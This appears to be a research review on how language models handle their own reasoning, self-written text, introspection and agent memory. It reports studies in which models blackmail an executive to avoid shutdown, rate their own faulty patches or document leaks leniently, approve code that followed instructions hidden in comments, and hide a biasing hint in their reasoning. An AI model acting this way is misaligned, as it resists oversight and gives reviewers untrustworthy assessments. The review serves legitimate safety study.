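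Edits can also mislead, because models sometimes copy an answer that appears in their context. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) replaced the answer in a model's own reasoning with the title of an irrelevant passage, while keeping the correct evidence in the context. This turned 51% of Qwen3 4B's correct answers and 58% of Qwen3 8B's into wrong ones. Deleting a reasoning step did so for only 11% and 5%, respectively.

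Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, separated the answer line from the working in school mathematics problems. Corrupting the last third of a worked solution cut the accuracy of a 3B model by 76 percentage points, but by only 4 points if the line stating the answer had been removed first. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters usually followed a wrong answer line even when all the working above it was correct. A 14B model did so 30% of the time and a 32B model 1%. Yet when small models wrote their own solutions, they rarely settled on the answer early. They can evidently use the steps while writing and then ignore them when reading a finished solution. (The solutions in the corruption tests came with the benchmark, so they don't show how models treat their own working.)

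### Why resampling is a better test

Reading the reasoning shows which sentences accompany an answer, but a sentence can accompany an answer without causing it. Resampling goes back to a chosen sentence and lets the model continue many times from just before it and from just after it. For a yes-or-no decision, the effect of sentence *i* is

P(yes | sentences 1 to *i*) − P(yes | sentences 1 to *i* − 1)

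If the model was going to say yes anyway, the two probabilities are the same and the sentence's effect is zero, however decisive it sounds.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, ran 100 continuations per sentence with a 14B version of DeepSeek-R1 on ten hard mathematics problems. They compared continuations that kept a sentence with those in which the model replaced it with something different. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits at four bits each make 20 bits. Its chance of reaching the right answer fell through sentences 6 to 12, then rose steeply in sentence 13, when it set out to convert the number to decimal. The conversion gave 419,430, which takes 19 bits. The model then identified the conflict with its earlier answer, checked its arithmetic, and worked out that the leading zero of the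 first digit doesn't count.

Sentence 13 contains no answer, and the model hasn't done the conversion yet, so forcing an answer there misses the sentence's importance. Forced answers made calculations look like the most influential sentences, while resampling ranked planning and backtracking highest. The commitment boundary has the same limitation. It marks the point where the model could state its final answer if interrupted, but the sentence that made that answer likely may have come much earlier.

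*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a sentence that merely follows a settled answer. Qwen3 8B was deciding whether to interview job applicants, and when it wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it went on to say no 99% of the time. The measured effect of that sentence was tiny, so the model must have been almost certain to say no just before writing it, though a reader would naturally take it as the deciding sentence. By contrast, writing that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of a yes by 7.5 percentage points for one résumé.

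Resampling also avoids a problem with handwritten edits, since models often ignore sentences they would never have written. Macar and colleagues studied a fictional scenario in which a model about to be shut down can blackmail an executive. Inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern had little effect if a person or another model had written them. Sentences with similar meanings had much larger effects if the model itself had produced them when resampled at that point, and some of these eliminated blackmail.

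The model may also repeat a deleted statement later, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the reasoning altogether. Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after a few attempts, and removing them hardly changed how often the models resorted to blackmail. Removing plans to use the executive's affair had a larger effect. On this evidence, the statements about survival are asserted content, although they read like beliefs that drive the behaviour. The test doesn't examine activations, so it can't exclude a motive that the models never put into words.

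### Which tasks fit each pattern

| Task | When the answer settles | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recall questions | Usually before or early in the reasoning | Boppana and colleagues |
| Anachronisms, social judgements, plausibility in sport | Mostly before the reasoning | Cox and colleagues |
| Calling a software tool | Sometimes before the reasoning | Esakkiraja and colleagues |
| Logical deduction | Largely during the reasoning | Cox and colleagues |
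| Hard science questions | Gradually for DeepSeek-R1, less clearly for GPT-OSS | Boppana and colleagues |
| Problems the model fails without reasoning | Often at a single sentence partway through | Scalena and colleagues |

The best guide to when the answer is settled is whether the model can answer without writing anything. With reasoning, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy rose from 65% to 90% on logical deduction but stayed at about 87% on anachronisms. It is harder to tell when a model decides whether to act. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined a model that chooses between acting and abstaining, and its results contrast with the early tool-call decisions. Probes on the model's activations did no better than a text-only classifier until three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then became almost perfect at the end, possibly because the model had written its decision down by then.

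Recall questions don't always fit the first pattern either. Macar and colleagues gave a 14B model MMLU questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They chose 40 cases in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint, then added its reasoning, one sentence at a time, to a prompt without the hint. The model chose the wrong answer more often as they added more sentences, usually with no sudden jump. The final sentences may have stated the answer, but the rate was already rising well before them. The model's own text could therefore pass on the hint's bias even when the hint was absent. The hint seems to have worked partly by making the model reconsider less often, since the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in reasoning written with a hint.

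## Whether it matters that the model wrote the text itself

A model's own text can differ from other text in its context in three ways: the model generated it, it appears in the model's turn, and the prompt may label it as the model's own. Earlier experiments on Gemma models gave mixed evidence about which of these matters. Truth readings reversed in much the same way whether Gemma read a scripted conversation or wrote its own replies, but the bias towards an earlier short answer disappeared when the prompt credited the answer to another model. Several studies from 2026 separate these differences more carefully.

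### Certainty about the next word

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested whether models process their own text differently from similar text by other models. They measured entropy, which describes how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

*H* = −Σᵢ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

If only two words could come next and each has a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy is only 0.06. It would be zero if the model were certain.

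Five chat models answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work and what causes earthquakes. Each model then read all the answers as if they were its own replies, and the researchers measured its average entropy per token. Every model had its lowest entropy on the answers it had written. If one model had written more predictable prose, and that were the only cause, all five would have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers.

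Llama 3.1 70B was more certain when reading its own answers, even when they appeared in the user's turn, and putting them in the assistant's turn increased its certainty further. When the researchers told all five models to write as pirates, each was still most certain about its own text.

G. and Lindsey put entropy on a model's own text at three to four times lower than on other text, across model families and sizes. Their breakdown by size doesn't support this for the smallest models. The gap was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. (A more dramatic contrast, a median of 0.02 nats against 1.74, compares Llama's chat answers with web pages, so it mixes authorship with style and format.)

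### Before and after post-training

The effect seems to come from post-training, the further training that turns a next-word predictor into a chat assistant. The base version of Llama, which had no such training, was about equally certain whichever model had written the answers. But the base model was reading answers by its post-trained successor and none of its own. A second experiment avoided this problem by using OLMo-3 32B, an open model whose developers released versions from several stages of training, and having each version read text it had written itself.

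| Version of OLMo-3 | Own text in the model's turn | Own text elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Almost no difference from other models' text | Almost no difference |
| After training on example answers | Lower entropy | Higher entropy |
| After training on pairs of better and worse answers | Lower | Lower |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with the gap widening most |

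The first two stages of post-training use a fixed set of answers rather than ones the model generates as it learns. A model can therefore treat its own output differently from other text without having been trained on that output. G. and Lindsey found this surprising and could not fully explain it.

### Input surprise

Part of the explanation seems to be how well each incoming token matches what the model had just predicted. The surprise of a token is *S* = −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. If two possible words have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their surprises are 0.11 and 2.30. The average surprise, weighted by probability, is the entropy *H*, which here is 0.33. A token with *S* above *H* is more surprising than average under the model's own prediction.

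To measure the effect, G. and Lindsey held a context fixed, added one token from a chosen rank in the model's predictions, and recorded the new entropy *H′*. The results roughly followed a straight line:

(*H′* − *H*)/*H* ≈ *a*(*S* − *H*)/*H* + *β*

The slope *a* was similar in the base and chat models, so in both, an unexpected word makes the next prediction less certain. The constant *β* was near zero on web text but strongly negative in chat, where entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. This difference may be partly due to position, since all the chat measurements came at the start of a reply, where a single word can determine much of the rest of the sentence.

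Steering Llama's activations towards high surprise raised its output entropy, and steering them towards low surprise lowered it, which supports a causal role for surprise. The researchers could also read the entropy from the activations, but steering along the direction they read it from changed the output by only about 0.04 nats in chat.

A model's own text is usually predictable to it, which could make the model more certain even if it doesn't represent who the author was. G. and Lindsey describe the effect as recognition, though they acknowledge not knowing how a model determines that text is its own. Another of their results suggests that authorship matters less than whether the text matches what the model was about to write. They asked Llama to describe haggis, took the opening of its reply, "Haggis is", and placed it after a request to think of any food. Llama's entropy over the rest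 of the reply was higher than after the original request. Llama had written the opening in both cases, but after the new request it didn't match what Llama was about to write.

### Why certainty about words is not belief

Entropy measures a model's uncertainty about the next word, which is different from its uncertainty about whether a claim is true. Models also have low entropy on text they have memorised, but memorising a fairy tale doesn't make it more believable. Conversely, a model that splits its probability between "660 °C" and "about 660 °C" has fairly high entropy but no doubt about the melting point of aluminium.

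None of these experiments tested whether a model relied on the claims in its own answers. Low entropy might still make an error harder to correct, since a correction often starts with an improbable word such as "Wait". To test this, researchers would have to put the same false claim into a model's own prose and into another model's, then compare how often the first model corrected it.

### Rating one's own work

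Ratings come closer to belief, because they require a judgement of the content. Many coding systems ask a model to review code it has just written. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten models rated the same work depending on where it appeared. In the baseline condition, the work was in the user's message in a new conversation. In another, it was in the model's previous turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In a third, the model produced the work and rated it in the same reply.

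GPT-5 wrote patches for faults in real software, and researchers ran the software's own tests to see which patches worked. GPT-5 rated working patches above faulty ones 99% of the time when it saw them in the user's message, 92% when they appeared in its previous turn, and 89% when it rated them in the same reply. Its accuracy fell because its ratings rose more for faulty patches than for working ones. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same patches and still put working ones above faulty ones 99% of the time when they appeared in its own turn.

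Some changes were extreme. Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave its leak of a confidential document a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline condition, but 0 when the leak was its own previous action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common. In another test, the researchers hid harmful instructions in a program's comments. One setting made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed them. Allowing Claude Sonnet 4 more reasoning had no consistent effect.

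The experiments allow a fairly clean separation of real authorship from position and label:

| Who wrote the work | Where it appeared | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| The rating model | Its own turn | Clearly more favourable |
| Another model | The rating model's own turn | Often little or none in coding tests |
| The rating model | The user's turn, with a statement that the model wrote it | Usually within half a point out of ten of other labels |

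Shared blind spots can't explain the first row, since the same model judged the same patch more accurately in a new conversation. The second row has exceptions. In a set of scenarios about scam emails and malware warnings, the rating model produced none of the actions, but ratings still became more lenient. With essays by other writers, seven of the ten models shifted the other way on average, judging the essays more harmful when the text appeared in the model's own turn.

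The second row also seems to conflict with Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models favoured any multiple-choice option placed in their own turn. The results may differ because a single option shows almost nothing about who wrote it, whereas a long patch has a style and a way of solving the problem that may or may not match the model's own.

Approving a patch is an action, so these results show more than a changed opinion. But the change is shallow, because the model can still detect the fault once the patch is moved to a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues point out that a developer who tests a reviewing model only on other writers' code will overestimate how well the model reviews its own code.

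### When the label does matter

Stating authorship made little difference in the code reviews, but the word "your" had led GPT-4o to adopt moral positions it had never held. Wang and Koch tested the two parts of the phrase "Note that your previous answer was" separately. In Qwen-3.7-Max, "your" alone raised adoption of the planted position from 10% to 36%. The effect appeared in GPT-4o only when both parts were present, and GPT-5.4 hardly responded to either.

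The two studies gave the models different things to judge. A model can inspect a patch for faults regardless of who is labelled as its author. But when a model sees only a numerical rating of a moral dilemma, with no reasons given, the supposed author is one of the few things it can use to judge that rating.

The label also seems to affect whether a model adopts a position, but not whether it later keeps it. When GPT-4o faced a counterargument to a position it had adopted, it was about equally likely to keep the position whether the prompt had credited it to GPT-4o, the user or another AI.

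### Remembering who supplied a word

A model that can tell its own guesses from the user's facts could treat the guesses with more caution. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested whether six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families could make this distinction, using a memory task from psychology. The model was given either a pair of words and had to copy the second, or a single word and had to make up a partner for it. Later it had to report whether the second word had come from the user or from itself. The model had written that word in its own turn in both cases, so the markers showing whose turn it was did not reveal the answer.

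When asked immediately, all six models recognized every word they had made up as their own. When asked after a block of 10 or 20 pairs, without feedback, they correctly attributed 38% of their own words and 76% of the supplied ones. Most of the models were close to chance at telling the two apart and leaned towards crediting the user, although Llama 3.3 70B did much better. That leaning can produce the gap even if models remember supplied words no better than their own, since a model that always credited the user would score 0% on its own words and 100% on the supplied ones.

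Feedback brought both averages to about 57%, but it made Gemma 3 12B systematically give the wrong source. The researchers left the context length at the software's default setting, so the earliest pairs may have been cut from the input in long runs. But the gap between a model's own words and supplied words was about the same after 10 pairs as after 20.

The tendency to attribute text to the user could turn a model's guess into a belief, because a model that mistakes its own guess for something the user said may give it the same weight as a user's statement. However, the experiment used single words, which contain no claim for a model to rely on. Ranjan and colleagues also did not test any of the leading commercial models.

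### Inserted reasoning against a stable preference

In the word-pair task, the model had no prior view. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested what happens when inserted text conflicts with a preference the model already has. They asked models to choose between two options, such as indie and blockbuster games, wording each question seven ways, and kept only the questions on which a model made the same choice every time. They then placed reasoning for the other option in the model's turn, cut it off mid-sentence, and let the model continue.

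Claude Opus 4.5 moved back towards its own preference in 48.6% of cases, including those where it only hedged away from the inserted position. In more than half the cases, then, it followed the inserted reasoning over a preference it had kept through seven rewordings.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked the models whether any of their earlier text had come from somebody else. Detecting the insertion barely correlated with resisting it (0.08 across all models and kinds of insertion). In about a quarter of the cases with inserted reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference and still answered that it had written everything itself. Evidently, a model can also follow inserted text that it detects as foreign. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether models detected the insertion, while a conflict with their preference mainly affected whether they resisted it.

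### Disowning an inserted word

When a model disowns text, it might reread the conversation and decide that the text doesn't fit, or it might check the text against what it had been about to write. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, designed an experiment to distinguish these possibilities in Anthropic's Claude models. The model was asked to read a sentence and say what word came to mind. Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", in the model's turn, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models typically called it an accident.

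Lindsey then repeated the exchange while adding a direction for "bread" to the activations that came before the inserted word. Lindsey found this direction by recording the model's activations when someone asked it to talk about bread and subtracting the average for other words. With the direction added, Claude Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept that it had intended the word, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

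Two controls in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* make this more convincing. Adding the direction later, while the model read the question about whether it had meant the word, did not have a similar effect. The model could also still repeat the original sentence, so the intervention had not just made it misread the text. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Lindsey concluded that these models refer back to their earlier activations to judge whether an output was their own, but cautioned that such abilities are unreliable and still fail most of the time.

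G. and Lindsey found a related result in Llama 3.1 70B. After the model had answered a request to think of a food, they replaced its stored activations for that request with those for "Describe haggis". The model then reported that someone had inserted the start of its answer, although it had chosen the food freely. The swap had this effect at some point in the reply for all eight topics they tried. They took this as evidence that the model compares its answer with a stored intention. But the swap also changes the request the model sees, and an answer about pizza would be an odd response to "Describe haggis" whatever the model had intended. Lindsey's experiment is stronger on this point because it checked that the model still read the sentence correctly.

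The Llama experiment shows that the mechanism the model uses to report an insertion is different from the one that makes it less certain after an insertion. When the researchers applied only the part of the swap that lay along the surprise and entropy directions, the model's verdict did not change. Applying only the remaining part reproduced the swap's whole effect.

### The objection to tests of introspection

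Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that models may report only that something is unusual, without monitoring their internal states. They examined another of Lindsey's tasks, in which a model must say whether researchers have injected a "thought" into its activations. Every trial is either normal or altered, so a model that merely notices something odd would give the same answers as one that detects the injection.

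In additional trials, the prompt stated that the model was obsessed with some concept, but nobody changed the model's activations. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials, even when they could have answered that the prompt was responsible. In an earlier version of the test, Llama 3.1 70B detected injections well when it had two possible answers and performed near chance when it had three.

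Singh and colleagues did not test the inserted-word task, and their objection only partly applies to it. When Claude calls "bread" an accident, it may only mean that the word doesn't fit, and the added direction may make it fit. But the timing control indicates that the verdict depends on activations from before the word, and nobody could recover those activations from the conversation alone. It is less clear whether the model represents them as its own intention. A more useful test of belief would insert the sentence "aluminium melts at 460 °C", use the same method to make the model accept it as intended, and then ask for the furnace setting.

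Other work on injected thoughts supports both sides. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that two large open models often detected that something had happened without identifying what. When Qwen3 235B named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time, which fits the idea that it detected a general oddity. But neither model ever reported an injected thought when the researchers put an out-of-place word in the model's turn and left its activations alone, so not every oddity leads to such a report.

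*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes another concern, causal bypassing, in which an intervention may produce a correct report without acting through the internal state being reported. The strongest reply so far comes from *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), which identified internal components that affect both whether a model reports an intervention and where in the text it locates the intervention. A model with only a vague sense that something was odd probably couldn't identify the location. The study's evidence that the model represents its own state rather than just reacting to it is still only indirect.

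## An agent's record of its own work, in context and in stored notes

An agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, often with software tools. Its earlier steps usually stay in its context while it works, and many agents also save notes for later tasks. Models often fail to take back a wrong answer, and in an agent that answer can affect hundreds of later steps. A record full of errors can also do harm even when the agent does not rely on any false claim in it.

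### Errors in a running total

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the user named a word and the model added that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time.

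If a model gets each step right with the same probability *p*, its chance of finishing *t* steps without a mistake is *pᵗ*. This chance falls to one half after about

*H* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

steps. A model with *p* = 0.99 would manage 69 steps, and one with *p* = 0.995 would manage 138. But for Qwen3 32B, the best model in this comparison, the chance fell below one half within 15 turns. Its accuracy was nearly perfect at the start and did not stay there.

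An early mistake does not explain this decline, because the researchers checked only whether the model added correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the true total is 100, the model has written 112, and the next word is worth 30, then 142 counts as correct.

Sinha and colleagues considered two other explanations. The context gets longer with every turn, and models tend to do worse with long contexts. The context also fills up with the model's own mistakes, and seeing them might make new mistakes more likely, which they call self-conditioning. To separate the two effects, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier answer is right, any decline must come from length. If accuracy falls further as the share of errors rises, the errors are causing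 the further decline, since the length hasn't changed.

Both effects appeared, but larger models overcame only the first. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they got worse as the researchers added errors to it.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. In thinking mode, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed at the task rather than to continue the text plausibly. Another possible reason they give is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model thinks about each turn afresh. In the reasoning they inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. Prompting ordinary models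 to reason step by step did not have the same benefit. Removing earlier turns from the context helped those models, but asking them to check their answers was not enough.

The researchers explain self-conditioning by noting that the model predicts the most likely continuation of its context, and a record full of errors is most likely to continue with another error. This looks more like playing the part of someone who is bad at arithmetic than holding a false belief about the sum. Even if the model believed a wrong total from turn 99, that would give it no reason to add the next number incorrectly.

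### A wrong draft that the model has rejected

When a model keeps a running total, its earlier output contains little to copy except the error rate. A failed solution to a mathematics problem also contains a method, which the model may follow in its next attempt. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Contextual Drag* on 11 reasoning models and eight kinds of task. They chose problems that the strongest open models solved only some of the time, and put one or two failed solutions in the context. They prompted each model to check these solutions before writing a new one.

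The table gives accuracy on 13 problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each problem.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| Nemotron 32B | 78.4% | 61.5% | 51.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

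Most open models lost 10 to 20 percentage points on competition mathematics. The commercial models lost much less, and on some problem sets they lost nothing.

The researchers tested what the models took from the drafts with the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Any solution can be drawn as a tree of operations, so the number of edits needed to turn one tree into another measures how different two solutions are. After reading a wrong draft, models wrote solutions that were closer to that draft than the ones they wrote without it. They reused part of the draft's structure even when they did not copy its answer.

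Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not solve the problem. Accuracy still fell on most benchmarks, although not on the knowledge questions of MMLU. Cheng and colleagues then looked only at attempts in which the model itself had judged the draft incorrect. Here the models differed. The Nemotron models recovered, and sometimes did better than with no draft at all. GPT-OSS-20B solved only 28.5% of its AIME 2024 problems after rejecting the draft, compared with 51.9% when it had never seen one. (The comparison is rough, because the model rejected drafts more often on some problems than on others.)

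In this test, GPT-OSS-20B labeled the draft wrong, and there is no sign that it accepted the draft's answer despite this. Its own attempt still took a similar approach and failed. A claim can therefore affect a model's work without being an operative belief, so a drop in performance is poor evidence of belief.

Most models in these tests read drafts by other models, but Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-20B revise its own answer over several rounds. Its accuracy gradually fell. Accuracy steadily improved when they instead took a majority vote among a growing number of independent attempts, each made without seeing the earlier ones.

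### The effect of repetition

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) measured how a model answers after the same mistake appears repeatedly in its context. They built conversations in which the user asks one multiple-choice question several times, the model's turn gives the same wrong answer each time, and the user then asks once more. They use "pigeonholing" to mean the way such a context narrows a model's answers.

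The table covers seven small open models on graduate-level science questions with four options. The first three columns of figures show what share of the models' wrong answers repeated the planted one. If the wrong answers were spread evenly, this share would be 33%. The last two columns give the entropy of 50 answers to the same question, which is 2 if the model picks all four options equally often and 0 if it always picks the same one.

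| Model | 2 repetitions | 5 repetitions | 10 repetitions | Entropy, none | Entropy, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 45% | 94% | 98% | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70% | 90% | 99% | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 58% | 65% | 75% | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67% | 83% | 90% | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% | 80% | 90% | 1.30 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 72% | 77% | 1.16 | 0.48 |
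| Qwen3 4B | 87% | 90% | 94% | 0.78 | 0.02 |

Nam and colleagues report that over 75% of wrong choices came from repeating the mistake in the context, but that holds for all seven models only after ten repetitions. They also describe the falling entropy as rising confidence, but entropy measures only how consistently a model gives the same answer.

Accuracy also fell with repetition. Across six benchmarks, three of the models' accuracy fell by 10 to 42% after one planted mistake and by 24 to 62% after five. A model's earlier performance on a question poorly predicted whether it would resist. The planted answers were random wrong options, so the models were repeating mistakes they might never have made themselves.

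Copying explains much of this, since the context shows the same question and reply up to ten times. Another test by the same researchers supports this explanation because it involved no false claim. They showed models a correct but unusual program, presented it as the model's own earlier answer, and then asked for a solution 50 times. On three of five problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote an identical program all 50 times. On one of those three, it exactly reproduced the sample program, a table listing the answer for every possible input.

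### Resisting errors that are still in view

The simplest remedy is to remove the errors. Models usually return to their factual answers once a false claim is no longer in the context, and the results on running totals suggest the same. But deleting the whole history also deletes correct work, so researchers have tried to keep the useful parts.

Cheng and colleagues had models plan a solution without the draft, then keep only the draft's correct and useful steps. On graduate-level science questions, this raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 16.9% to 43.7%, close to the 47.0% it reached with no draft. On competition problems, the method recovered less of the lost accuracy, raising it from 20.5% to 45.8%, compared with 58.6% without a draft. The method depends on the model's own judgment of which steps are correct, and it at least doubles the computation.

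They also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start from scratch whenever it found an error in a draft. Its accuracy with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on AIME 2024 but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on AIME 2025. The trained model also made less use of correct drafts.

Nam and colleagues planted mistakes in the conversations they used for reinforcement learning. They then tested Qwen2.5 3B on reasoning about other people's minds, with three planted mistakes in the context. It scored 69% after this training and 48.5% after the same training without planted mistakes. The training made models better at ignoring errors that someone else had put in the context, but it did not reliably help them improve over their own successive attempts, which also requires knowing how to solve the problem.

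### How a wrong note can confirm itself

Stored notes bring errors back after the original context has gone. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, give the example of an agent whose requests to an online service, API X, keep timing out. The service may only be limiting requests for a while, but the agent concludes that it is broken. The mistake can then support itself:

1. The agent writes "API X failed" in its notes and leaves out the possibility that the fault is temporary.
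2. In a later session, the software finds the note and places it in the context.
3. The agent avoids API X, so it never sees the service working.
4. It stores a record of finishing the job without API X. When it later looks through its records for lessons, it may write "avoid API X" as if the new record were further evidence.

The agent now has two notes against API X, but it has learned nothing about the service since the first timeouts.

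A wrong note can survive even when the agent sees evidence against it. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *KEEPER*, studied an agent that rewrites a summary of its progress after every step. In one run, the agent wrote that it was in the bathroom and that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The next observation showed a kitchen and an empty pot. The agent corrected the room but kept repeating the claim about the pot, even as it saw the empty pot several more times. Eventually the claim became vague and then disappeared, without the agent correcting it. The summary was later wrong about the room again. The researchers selected this run afterwards, so it shows that such errors occur but not how common they are.

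### Storing everything or only correct work

Whether errors in memory grow or fade depends largely on what the agent stores. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared four storage rules in three agents built on GPT-4o-mini. One agent wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned a car's route, and one identified attacks on networked devices. For each new task, the software retrieved one to four similar past tasks, and what the agent had done on them, as examples to follow.

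| What the agent added to its memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything it did | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Work that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Work that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, even though it left the agents with far more examples. (The last rule stands in for a human who checks each piece of work.)

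The researchers explain these results by what they call experience-following. When a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output closely resembles the stored output, whether or not that output was right. This correlation alone is weak evidence, since similar driving situations call for similar routes anyway. In a better test, the researchers replaced the driving agent's stored routes with correct ones, while the software retrieved the same past tasks as before. The difference in success between the two versions measures the harm done by errors in memory.

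When the agent stored everything, or everything that a language model had approved, this difference grew as the agent worked through more tasks. Under the strictest rule, the difference shrank, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own records than with the corrected ones. Small errors still entered the memory under this rule, because a route counted as a success if it came within a set distance of the correct one, but they did not build up.

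### Rules drawn from past work

Many agents store records of what they did and also write general rules and strategies based on them. A rule can affect far more tasks than a single record. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a mistaken rule could reproduce itself. The agent follows the rule, its record of the task then contains the mistaken action, and when it later draws lessons from that record, it writes the same rule again. Deleting the original rule would not stop this, because the record would remain.

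In October 2026 they tested an agent that stores records of its actions and results but no rules. For each new task, it either uses similar records directly or writes guidance from them, which it discards when the task is over. It chooses according to what has worked on similar tasks. After ten rounds of learning on household, shopping and science tasks with three models, this agent succeeded on 59.9% of new tasks on average. Other agents that stored only records succeeded on 53.5%, those that stored only rules on 49.0%, and those that stored both on 49.3%.

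The researchers also compared two versions of their own design that differed only in whether the agent kept the guidance after using it. Discarding the guidance raised Llama 4 Scout's success rate on household tasks from 26.7% to 54.7%. The stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next improved much less, from 92.7% to 96.0%. Discarding it also improved both models' shopping results, by 12.3 and 6.7 percentage points.

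These comparisons are good evidence that stored rules can do harm, but much weaker evidence that they lead the agent to write more rules like them, because an agent that kept retrieving one bad rule would also do worse. Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier and later rules that would fit such a loop, but did not show that the earlier rules caused the later ones. Their own design could also pass on errors through its records.

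### A lesson from bad luck

In the experiments on storage, wrong notes mostly came from poor work. An agent can also do everything right, fail by chance, and draw the wrong lesson. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (October 2026) tested whether such a lesson changes what the agent does next. The experiment used 11 current models and examined one note and the next decision, not a full loop.

Each of 256 scenarios had a routine job, such as sending invoices, and two tools that could do it. In a log of at least 180 runs per tool, one tool succeeded 80 to 93% of the time and the other 50 to 70%. In the main condition, the previous run had used the better tool and failed because of a temporary fault. The model wrote a lesson from that run. A new session of the same model then saw the log, the result of the previous run and the lesson, and chose which tool to use first.

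The models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when they saw the lesson and in 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced it. In both conditions, they saw the same failure and the same log of hundreds of runs. The lesson added no evidence to these, but it still sometimes led the models to choose against the log.

Models varied widely around this average. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 27.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Kimi K3 chose it in 12.5% of cases when given its own lesson, but in 1,024 trials it never obeyed a note that simply ordered it to use the worse tool. Kimi K3 may have followed the lesson because the lesson gave reasons, or because the lesson read like its own writing. Nakayashiki's design does not separate these two explanations.

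Chance outcomes in one run did not always influence the next. When the previous run had used the worse tool and succeeded by luck, the lesson made almost no difference (0.4% against 0.3% with an irrelevant note). A lesson from a failure also had almost no effect if the new session included the information that the last run had succeeded. The effect was much smaller, at 4.2 percentage points instead of 18.1, in scenarios where the log included a statement that failures were unrelated to one another. Without that statement, a recent failure might mean that the better tool has developed a fault, so switching is not clearly a mistake. But models without a lesson hardly ever switched for that reason.

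### Deletion and outside checks

An agent can delete notes that have not helped. Xiong and colleagues tried a rule that removes a record once the agent has retrieved it several times with poor results on average. When they judged those results against the correct answers, accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.7% on health records, from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks, and by less than a point on driving. When a language model judged the results instead, the rule lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%, apparently because the model's judgments sometimes led to useful records being deleted.

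How well deletion works therefore depends on the check used to decide what to delete. The best results in these experiments came from comparing the agent's work with the correct answer, which an agent in ordinary use seldom has. Some jobs have a partial substitute, such as software tests that a program must pass. If the only check is another language model's opinion, the agent may delete good work and keep its errors.

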